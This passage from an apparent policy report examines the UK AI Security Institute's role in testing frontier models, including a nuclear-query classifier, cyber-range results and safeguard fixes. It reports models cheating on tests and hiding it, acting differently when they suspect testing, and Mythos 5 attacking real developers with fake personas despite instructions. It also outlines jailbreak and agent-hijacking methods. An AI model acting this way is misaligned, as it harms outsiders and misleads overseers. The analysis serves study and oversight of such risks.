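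An agreement with Washington has its own weakness, because a president who can withdraw a request after 17 days can also make a new one. Hurel proposes that governments and companies agree on published standards for who gets access, on what terms and for how long. Companies could then resist pressure more easily, because they would no longer each be negotiating alone.

Britain could also try to rely less on American permission. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes the researchers' proposal for a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to develop advanced models. AISI could presumably test whatever the consortium built, but it would still need permission to access the American models that prompted the concern.

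Narayan prefers to build bargaining power. In evidence that July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he described a "ladder of strategic leverage" in which Britain would secure enough of what it cannot make, find more than one supplier, and build British products in selected areas. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the last step as becoming "indispensable". Narayan was talking mainly about chips and computing power, where Britain can look for another supplier, but AISI can get an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model only from the company that made it.

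Neither a duty to submit models nor an agreement with Washington would oblige a company to act on what AISI finds. Obliging it to act would require a further power to delay a release or set conditions on it. The Commons committee lists the lack of access and the lack of a power to stop deployment as separate gaps.

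## What government testers offer that others cannot

In the decision rule, b includes only the value that a developer could not get from its own staff or a private firm. Those who expect AISI's influence to last attribute much of that value to classified expertise, meaning knowledge of weapons, intelligence or cyber threats that only people with government clearance may hold. This expertise is much more useful for some kinds of tests than for others, and a government can sometimes supply it without involving an AI institute.

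### Knowledge that companies cannot hold

The barrier is highest for nuclear weapons because American law restricts the knowledge itself. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from library books.

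In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public material and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had disclosed together, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction.

A company therefore cannot get around the secrecy by hiring physicists. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help a bomb-maker requires knowing the right answer, and a company that wrote a full answer key might create restricted data by doing so. Zhang and Henderson think a model that produced such a synthesis could also put its developer in breach of the Act. Developers thus have both legal and technical reasons to want the government's advice.

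Biology and chemistry have no comparable rule, and journals have published much of the relevant science. A company can hire virologists and chemists to write most of the questions it needs. It will find it harder to learn what past weapons programmes tried and abandoned, or which steps groups now trying to build such weapons fail at. A well-organised set of dangerous questions with correct answers would also be a safety risk, because it would help anyone who stole it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives no details of the institute's work in this area.

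Cyber skills are plentiful in the private sector, and security firms see attacks on thousands of customers. Governments also have intelligence about hostile states and can authorize tests of networks that outsiders may not touch. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), citing the Associated Press, describes such a test, which no private tester could lawfully have offered Anthropic.

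The US government also now has secret information that developers will want. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers, but a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model qualifies, because it is not allowed to see the threshold.

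Officials can help a company without sharing secret information with it. They can test a model inside a secure building and report only their conclusions, or remove sensitive details from a list of warning signs so that engineers without security clearances can read it. They can also label a company's own test questions as dangerous or harmless without giving reasons. But if a company submitted a hundred versions of one question, changing a detail each time, the labels might reveal which detail mattered. Officials therefore have to limit how many questions they label and how detailed the labels are.

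### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear filter

The best-documented example is a filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The filter is a classifier that has to distinguish people who want help with a weapon from the far larger number who ask about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes the work in roughly this order:

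1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret setting before.
2. The NNSA drew on this testing to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
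3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. This avoided showing officials any customer's conversations.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

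In preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query, which makes it possible to work out what share of the test set (h) was harmful:

(1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962

This implies that about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, the filter would have missed about 11 of the roughly 220 weapons queries and passed all 80 or so harmless ones.

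It is encouraging that the filter flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Real traffic also has a very different mix of harmless and dangerous conversations. Suppose that one in 1,000 nuclear-related conversations is dangerous, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, which is more than ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation caught.

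Anthropic tested the filter on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the filter worked well in practice but gave no error rates for real traffic.

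Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she objects that the filter is pointless if Claude never had nuclear secrets in its training data. Morland's article is a fair answer, since he too worked without classified documents, and a model trained on the public literature might make the same connections.

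Her objection is stronger as a doubt about how much the NNSA contributed. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to build a second filter from open sources and compare the two, and its account includes no such comparison. Officials can clearly turn secret knowledge into a working tool, but it is unknown how much worse Anthropic would have done alone.

Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is also imperfect evidence for the influence of AI safety institutes, because Anthropic dealt directly with the weapons agency and its laboratories. Anthropic also needed them less once it had the filter, since the physics of a bomb changes slowly and one good list of warning signs may serve for years. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. Cyber knowledge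 goes out of date much faster, which should give a developer more reason to keep returning to government testers.

### AISI's links with the security services

Britain's AISI is close to the intelligence agencies, although more is publicly known about the people and partnerships involved than about the tests. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and a deputy national security adviser, Matt Collins, both sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board, which the government appointed in 2023.

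The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has the most visible role in AISI's testing. It works with AISI and other experts to identify ways AI could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. AISI then works out which abilities a model would need for each one and builds tests for them. Its research agenda mentions more than 80 automated cyber tests. Specialists also question models by hand, because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what models can do. Secret intelligence could improve the choice of attack scenarios without being included in the test questions.

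AISI also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research arm. The AI Now Institute took this partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*). GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and AISI are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which began with £8.22 million of government money, according to Sims. AISI develops its scenarios for testing criminal misuse with the Home Office and law enforcement.

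None of this shows how often a GCHQ analyst or a Dstl chemist grades a model's answers. AISI says it can't publish all its methods because its work is too sensitive, and there seems to be no British equivalent of Anthropic's account of the NNSA project.

Finding the weaknesses that Anthropic has published from British and American testing mostly required skill with AI systems. The testers got past filters by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed an exchange, writing requests in cipher, and breaking harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. A good private red team could have tried all of these methods. But a company is unlikely to publish a weakness that testers found with classified knowledge, so the published examples probably understate what that knowledge contributes.

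### Who else could run each test

Developers' own teams have advantages no outsider can match. They know how they trained a model, can alter its weights, and can start testing months before anyone else sees it. But outsiders cannot check the developers' results. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models.

METR and Apollo Research now do a good deal of outside testing. When Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic planned to have METR carry out an independent review. The two groups specialise in autonomy and deception, where governments have little classified knowledge to contribute because no intelligence agency has decades of experience with AI agents that escape supervision. AISI has built 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, but this took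 researchers and computing power, which private groups can also acquire.

Companies can also pay commercial red teams to attack their safeguards, or offer rewards to anyone who reports a weakness. Anthropic says these rewards bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems.

| Kind of test | What a government can add | Who else could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Secret design knowledge and authority to handle it | CAISI with the Energy Department's laboratories, or the NNSA directly |
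| Chemical and biological weapons | Knowledge of weapons programmes and current threats | Developers and specialist firms for most questions, CAISI for the secret part |
| Cyberattacks | Intelligence on attackers and access to government networks | Developers and security firms for most tests, CAISI and the NSA for the rest |
| Breaking safeguards | Some knowledge of how serious attackers behave | Developers, commercial red teams, members of the public, CAISI |
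| Acting without supervision | Little that is secret | METR and developers |
| Deception and recognising tests | Little that is secret | Apollo, METR and developers |

The boundary between public and private testers can shift. Staff at private firms can hold security clearances, as many defence contractors' employees do, though a government decides who gets one and for what work. Private testers could also get deeper access to models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, recommends common levels of access and shared security rules, such as time limits and giving testers only what they need. If developers adopted these, more of them might trust private firms with model versions they would now show only to a government.

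### Whether CAISI could replace AISI

CAISI can already give an American developer most of the secret knowledge that AISI could. It chairs TRAINS, a group of government agencies that tests AI for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

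CAISI can also work directly with classified material, and its 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none.

Much of what British officials could teach OpenAI or Anthropic is probably also available from the US government. The two countries have shared nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958 and cooperate closely on intelligence. Britain must still hold some secrets that the United States lacks, because it has its own nuclear weapons, chemical defence laboratories and intelligence agency.

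AISI's advantage over CAISI is capacity, thanks to its larger staff and budget. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a post in which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also says that AISI has more overall capacity. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI had tested more than 30 models by late April. These figures are not directly comparable because a single model can go through several evaluations.

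A second team is worth having even when the first is good, because the search for weaknesses is open-ended. Suppose CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) would each find 60% of the serious flaws in a model, and that neither is more likely to find a flaw if the other has found it. Together they would find 84%. AISI would then add 24 percentage points, not the full 60, and would add less if the teams used similar methods. In practice they often work together, and AISI credits this cooperation for some of its success with Anthropic and OpenAI.

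If Britain's advantage lies in staff and money, the United States could remove it. Matching AISI's budget would cost roughly $70 million more a year, which is very little for the US government. Hiring good people would take longer, especially for a centre that has had trouble keeping a director. By Stan's account, the White House's September request concerned who went first, so it is not evidence that officials thought their own review made AISI's unnecessary.

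### Who received Mythos Preview, and why

The best evidence of how much a developer values AISI's expertise comes from April 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, as the main partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 other organisations also got access. The NSA was reportedly using the model by late April (Curry, 2026, *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*). The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

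Other governments could only discuss the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how it worked but could not test it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with Anthropic's executives in April, according to The Logic. Canada got access only in June, through its cyber centre, when Anthropic extended Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, Global News reported. Australia joined in the same expansion, according to Australian MP Kate Chaney's summary, *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was next, but it did not begin testing a Mythos model until September.

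The Decoder attributes Britain's early access to its expertise. By its account, Anthropic was willing to work with Europeans but had no European counterpart with comparable technical skill. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in the autumn of 2025 important posts were vacant, pay was rigid and hiring was slow. Britain's AISI could pay above normal government rates.

Britain's testing expertise seems to explain its access to Mythos Preview better than its close alliance with the United States does. Canada and Australia are also close American allies, and both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group with Britain and the United States. In March, Australia also signed an agreement with Anthropic that promised joint safety evaluations and resembled the company's arrangements with Britain, the United States and Japan. Yet neither Australia nor Japan was among the governments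 that received the model in April, so an alliance and a signed agreement were evidently not enough.

The US government may still have decided which countries Anthropic could consider. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies and organisations access. Particle's *EU Escalates Push for Access to Anthropic's Cyber‑Capable Mythos*, a news aggregator's summary, says Anthropic told EU officials it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with other governments. If so, a French institute as good as AISI might also have had to wait. No such institute existed, so the events of April don't show whether it would have.

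The June expansion of Glasswing included the Canadian and Australian institutes, which had hardly caught up with AISI in two months. This does not show that expertise is unimportant, because Glasswing gave organisations the model so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Judging how dangerous the model itself was, as AISI did, takes different skills.

Governments also had ways other than expertise to get access to a frontier model that year. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the EU access to its new model while Anthropic was still holding back Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

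The most likely explanation for April is that Britain needed both advantages. Its ties with the United States made access acceptable, and AISI's skill put it ahead of other allies. AISI was just as skilled in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models. Earlier that month, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had written that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

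## The credibility of government tests and its value to developers

A credible test result can help a developer even when its engineers learn nothing new from it, because the people who need convincing are outside the company. Classified expertise, by contrast, helps only if the engineers learn something from it.

### Why outsiders might believe AISI

A company that tests its own model is also under pressure to launch on time. Private testers are more detached, but developers often choose and pay them, and a firm that embarrasses its clients may lose work. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't lose money when a model does badly. It could still lose access to developers' models, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

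A rough calculation shows how much independence could be worth. Suppose an outsider thinks a model's safeguards are equally likely to be sound or faulty. The company's own team would give a clean report to 95% of sound systems but, with a launch approaching, also to 60% of faulty ones. After a clean report, the outsider should put the chance that the safeguards are sound at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

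A stricter tester that cleared only 20% of faulty systems would raise the figure to about 83%. It would have to be competent as well as independent, because an impartial tester that misses most faults will clear many faulty systems.

AISI has kept ministers' 2023 promise that it would not declare any system safe, so a developer can only advertise that AISI tested its model and quote the findings. In July 2026, Anthropic included AISI's findings word for word in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks), according to *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital. Anthropic presumably thought some readers would care about AISI's findings.

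Other gains to developers are mostly inferred. A bank might prefer a model that government testers have attacked and the developer has since patched. A regulator might treat a company more leniently if it had volunteered for testing, and an investor might see less risk of a scandal that forces a product off the market. These gains are plausible, but good evidence for them would be something like a purchasing contract that specifies an AISI test, or cheaper finance for developers that take part.

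### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

Outside confirmation mattered more for Claude Mythos Preview than for most models. Most people could not check Anthropic's statement that it was too dangerous for general release. Some critics dismissed the restrictions as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

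AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. Each challenge tests specific skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to use many of them in sequence.

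AISI therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete all of them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

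Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large on the corporate attack between two equally good versions more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer version, so anyone relying on the April figures would have underestimated the model that companies were using.

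Neither set of results showed whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organisation. The simulated intruder already had access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would perform against good defences.

If defenders had even a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would complete all of them undetected only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. But a real attacker can try many companies and may need to succeed at only one. The model was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better.

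### How the results affected Anthropic's claims

AISI supported Anthropic's main claim, calling Mythos Preview "a step up" from earlier models. It could also compare the model with records going back to 2023. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that models' cyber abilities, measured by the length of task they could complete, were doubling every eight months, which means almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond the faster trend.

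GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public, matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Developments Today quotes AISI as saying that Mythos Preview was probably not "a breakthrough specific to one model". The Decoder took the GPT-5.5 results as a sign that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* emphasised the failed attempts and the doubt about well-defended systems. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* described the assessment as balancing claims of marketing hype against claims of a major shift.

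Anthropic thus got independent support for its claim that the model was dangerous, but less for any suggestion that it was uniquely dangerous. The press coverage is the best-documented effect on the company's reputation. It is unknown whether the coverage helped Anthropic sell anything, and a finding that a model is good at hacking could put off some customers as easily as it attracts others.

People also had reasons other than AISI to take the claim seriously. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic's own announcement. XBOW, a private security firm, had ten experts test the model and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. It also concluded that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time was often just as effective and cheaper. Without AISI, Anthropic would still have had some outside confirmation, so only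 part of the credibility it gained belongs in b.

### Reasons to discount a government test

Outsiders can judge only what an institute publishes. At one point AISI had tested 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations, according to the business magazine Raconteur. It has published many more since, including some unfavorable to developers. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked third parties' software without permission more often than the company's earlier models did.

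Some of AISI's most useful publications combine results from many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. A minister can use such a report to see how fast the technology is advancing, but it is less helpful to a customer choosing between two products. When an institute publishes nothing about a particular model, outsiders can't tell whether the result was bad, uninteresting or secret.

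Short testing periods are another reason for doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring internal use of the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release are necessary but cannot be the main form of control. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI responded with several updates. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem then prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

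Developers can also quote results selectively. A company could quote the 73% from the April report on Mythos Preview to impress investors, or the failure on Cooling Tower to reassure the public. The problem gets worse with more testers. Suppose two of the strict testers from the earlier calculation examine a model independently and the developer publishes any clean report it gets. An outsider who knew this and saw a clean report should put the chance of sound safeguards at about 73% instead of 83%. AISI can limit the damage by publishing its own account, as it did with Mythos Preview.

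A test may also fail to measure what it is meant to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, that all of them cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get the same score as one that has the skill, unless someone reads the record of what it did. AISI also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes the results less reliable.

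When the American centre expanded its voluntary testing in 2026, it was also unclear what standards the centre would use, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Outsiders can learn little from a model passing a test if they don't know what it had to do to pass.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

That summer, one of AISI's own tests went badly wrong. The *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise with 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

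AISI's security team noticed unusual activity on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the models did not break out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It wrote that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

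AISI published all this on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It also planned an outside review by METR. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

The disclosure was incomplete because AISI did not name the five other models. AISI had also had some warning. The blogger Onyxdigital points out that the system card containing AISI's findings on Opus 5 came out on 24 July, four days before the discovery, and argues that AISI had measured the relevant ability accurately but had not used that knowledge to decide how tightly to contain the models. This is a serious criticism of a body whose main asset is its expertise, and AISI largely conceded it by admitting that its judgment was outdated.

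AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made three changes, which its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described on 1 October. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designed them. It could then resume most of its work. However, the pause meant that AISI could not offer developers these tests for about two months, which reduced b for reasons unrelated to law or goodwill.

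### Failures at commercial testers

AISI looks less careless when compared with other testers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during tests run by a commercial firm, Irregular, which described these cases as the same problem with its testing environment. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August the firm would not say whether other clients were affected. At least one other client, Google, was affected. Its case became public last, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, although Irregular had told all four companies in late July.

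AISI knew that its models could reach the internet but misjudged what they would do there. In the tests for Anthropic, by contrast, the testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

Anthropic's own checks also missed an incident at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. eWeek reports that during a cyber test, OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in the company's testing infrastructure, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

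A developer comparing testers after that summer would therefore have found no obviously safer alternative to AISI. But the incidents probably made every outside test more burdensome. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic called its incidents a failure of operational security and described new practices for outside evaluators. These practices take staff time from both developers and evaluators, which adds to c.

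### Whether disclosure protected AISI's standing

The early signs were good. Anthropic said in response to AISI's report that it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two organisations then agreed terms for a few researchers on each side to study the complete records. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute would play a key role in the standards work the prime minister had announced in September, and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

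It is hard to say how much of this was due to AISI's openness. The attempted attack took place in public, and GitHub and several of its users would have known about it, so AISI could not have counted on keeping it secret. Anthropic also had its own reasons to cooperate, since its model had caused most of the trouble and the company was investigating similar incidents. Silence would probably have done AISI more damage, especially if someone else had revealed the incident first. But an institute that depends on permission would struggle to survive a second failure of this kind, even if it admitted the failure promptly.

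### The October disagreement with Anthropic

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

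The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples. The rates for newer Anthropic models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI did not endorse that explanation. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had better values or behaved better because they suspected a test, and both explanations could be partly right.

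The disagreement is a good sign for AISI's credibility. The institute had worked closely with Anthropic and needed its cooperation, yet it declined to endorse the more flattering explanation. Customers who saw this would have more reason to believe AISI when it reported good news.

AISI also had an interest in the explanation, because the more the incident was due to flaws in Mythos 5, the less it reflected on AISI's test setup. The METR review should help with this, although METR is not completely independent of AISI, having built its own testing platform on AISI's Inspect. AISI's researchers also say they lacked the information about training needed to explain the models' behaviour with confidence. Anthropic has that information, so AISI has to rely on the company it is testing for this part of the explanation.

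## What developers have changed after government testing

An accurate finding from a credible tester still leaves the developer to decide what to do about it. The possible responses differ widely in cost:

1. Repair the weakness, which may take engineers anything from a day to a few weeks.
2. Redesign the safeguards, which takes longer and may make the product slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests.
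3. Delay the release, or narrow it to fewer customers or fewer abilities, and lose sales in the meantime.
4. Abandon the release and lose most of the money spent on the model.

A developer that learns of a fault will weigh what it would gain from a change against what it would lose. If the gain is larger, the developer will want to make the change as soon as it understands the fault. The institute has then influenced the developer by supplying information, but it has not shown leverage. It shows leverage only when the loss is larger and the developer makes the change anyway because of the institute.

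A company would choose on its own to make a $200,000 repair that saves it an expected $2 million, but it would rather avoid a month's delay that costs it $100 million and saves it an expected $30 million, even if the delay spares the public much greater harm. Governments most need leverage in cases like the delay, where the company pays for the change and other people get most of the benefit.

Outsiders seldom know either figure. The four levels are a rough substitute, since a developer is more likely to resist an expensive change than a cheap one. They can mislead, though, because a company may welcome an expensive redesign that protects its reputation but resist adding one embarrassing paragraph to a safety report.

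### What Anthropic and OpenAI repaired in 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 12 September 2025. Both companies had given the government testers far more access than customers get. Anthropic let AISI and CAISI attack several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters for detecting attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also showed them known weaknesses and its detailed rules on which requests it prohibits.

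OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, AI models that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so AISI could test the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The two companies described these weaknesses and responses:

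| Developer | Tester | Weakness | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | False statements in a prompt got past early filters | Patched the filters |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Harmful exchanges in an encoded form escaped detection | Restructured the safeguards |
| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Filters missed disguised or fragmented text | Improved detection and filtering |
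| Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | An automated system turned a weak attack into a strong one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | CAISI | An attacker could take over a session of ChatGPT Agent | Fixed the flaws within one business day |
| OpenAI | AISI | Broad attacks got past the monitors | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against those attacks |
| OpenAI | AISI | Harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation | Changed the product's configuration |

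Anthropic's restructuring required the most work of any change in either account. The testers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different dangerous requests. Anthropic decided that the same weakness would let other attacks through, so it changed the design to deal with the whole class instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic did not say which institute had found the attack, how long the restructuring took, or whether it delayed a product.

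CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* made a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic had, reporting that the flaw was so severe that the company restructured its entire safeguard architecture. Even if that is accurate, the redesign is weak evidence of leverage, because Anthropic had built the filters to stop universal jailbreaks and already had good reason to fix them when they failed.

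CAISI found a more serious problem that was much easier to fix in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the system before it attacked the released product. It found two conventional software flaws that looked harmless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any other website where the user had logged in.

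OpenAI says CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did. If CyberScoop were right, CAISI would have changed the company's mind about a risk it had dismissed, which would be better evidence of influence. OpenAI's account is probably more reliable, since CyberScoop was reporting on that account.

AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed reports on biological safeguards. Some led to changes in the product, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI could also use the attacks AISI discovered to test later versions of its monitors, even after it had fixed the original faults.

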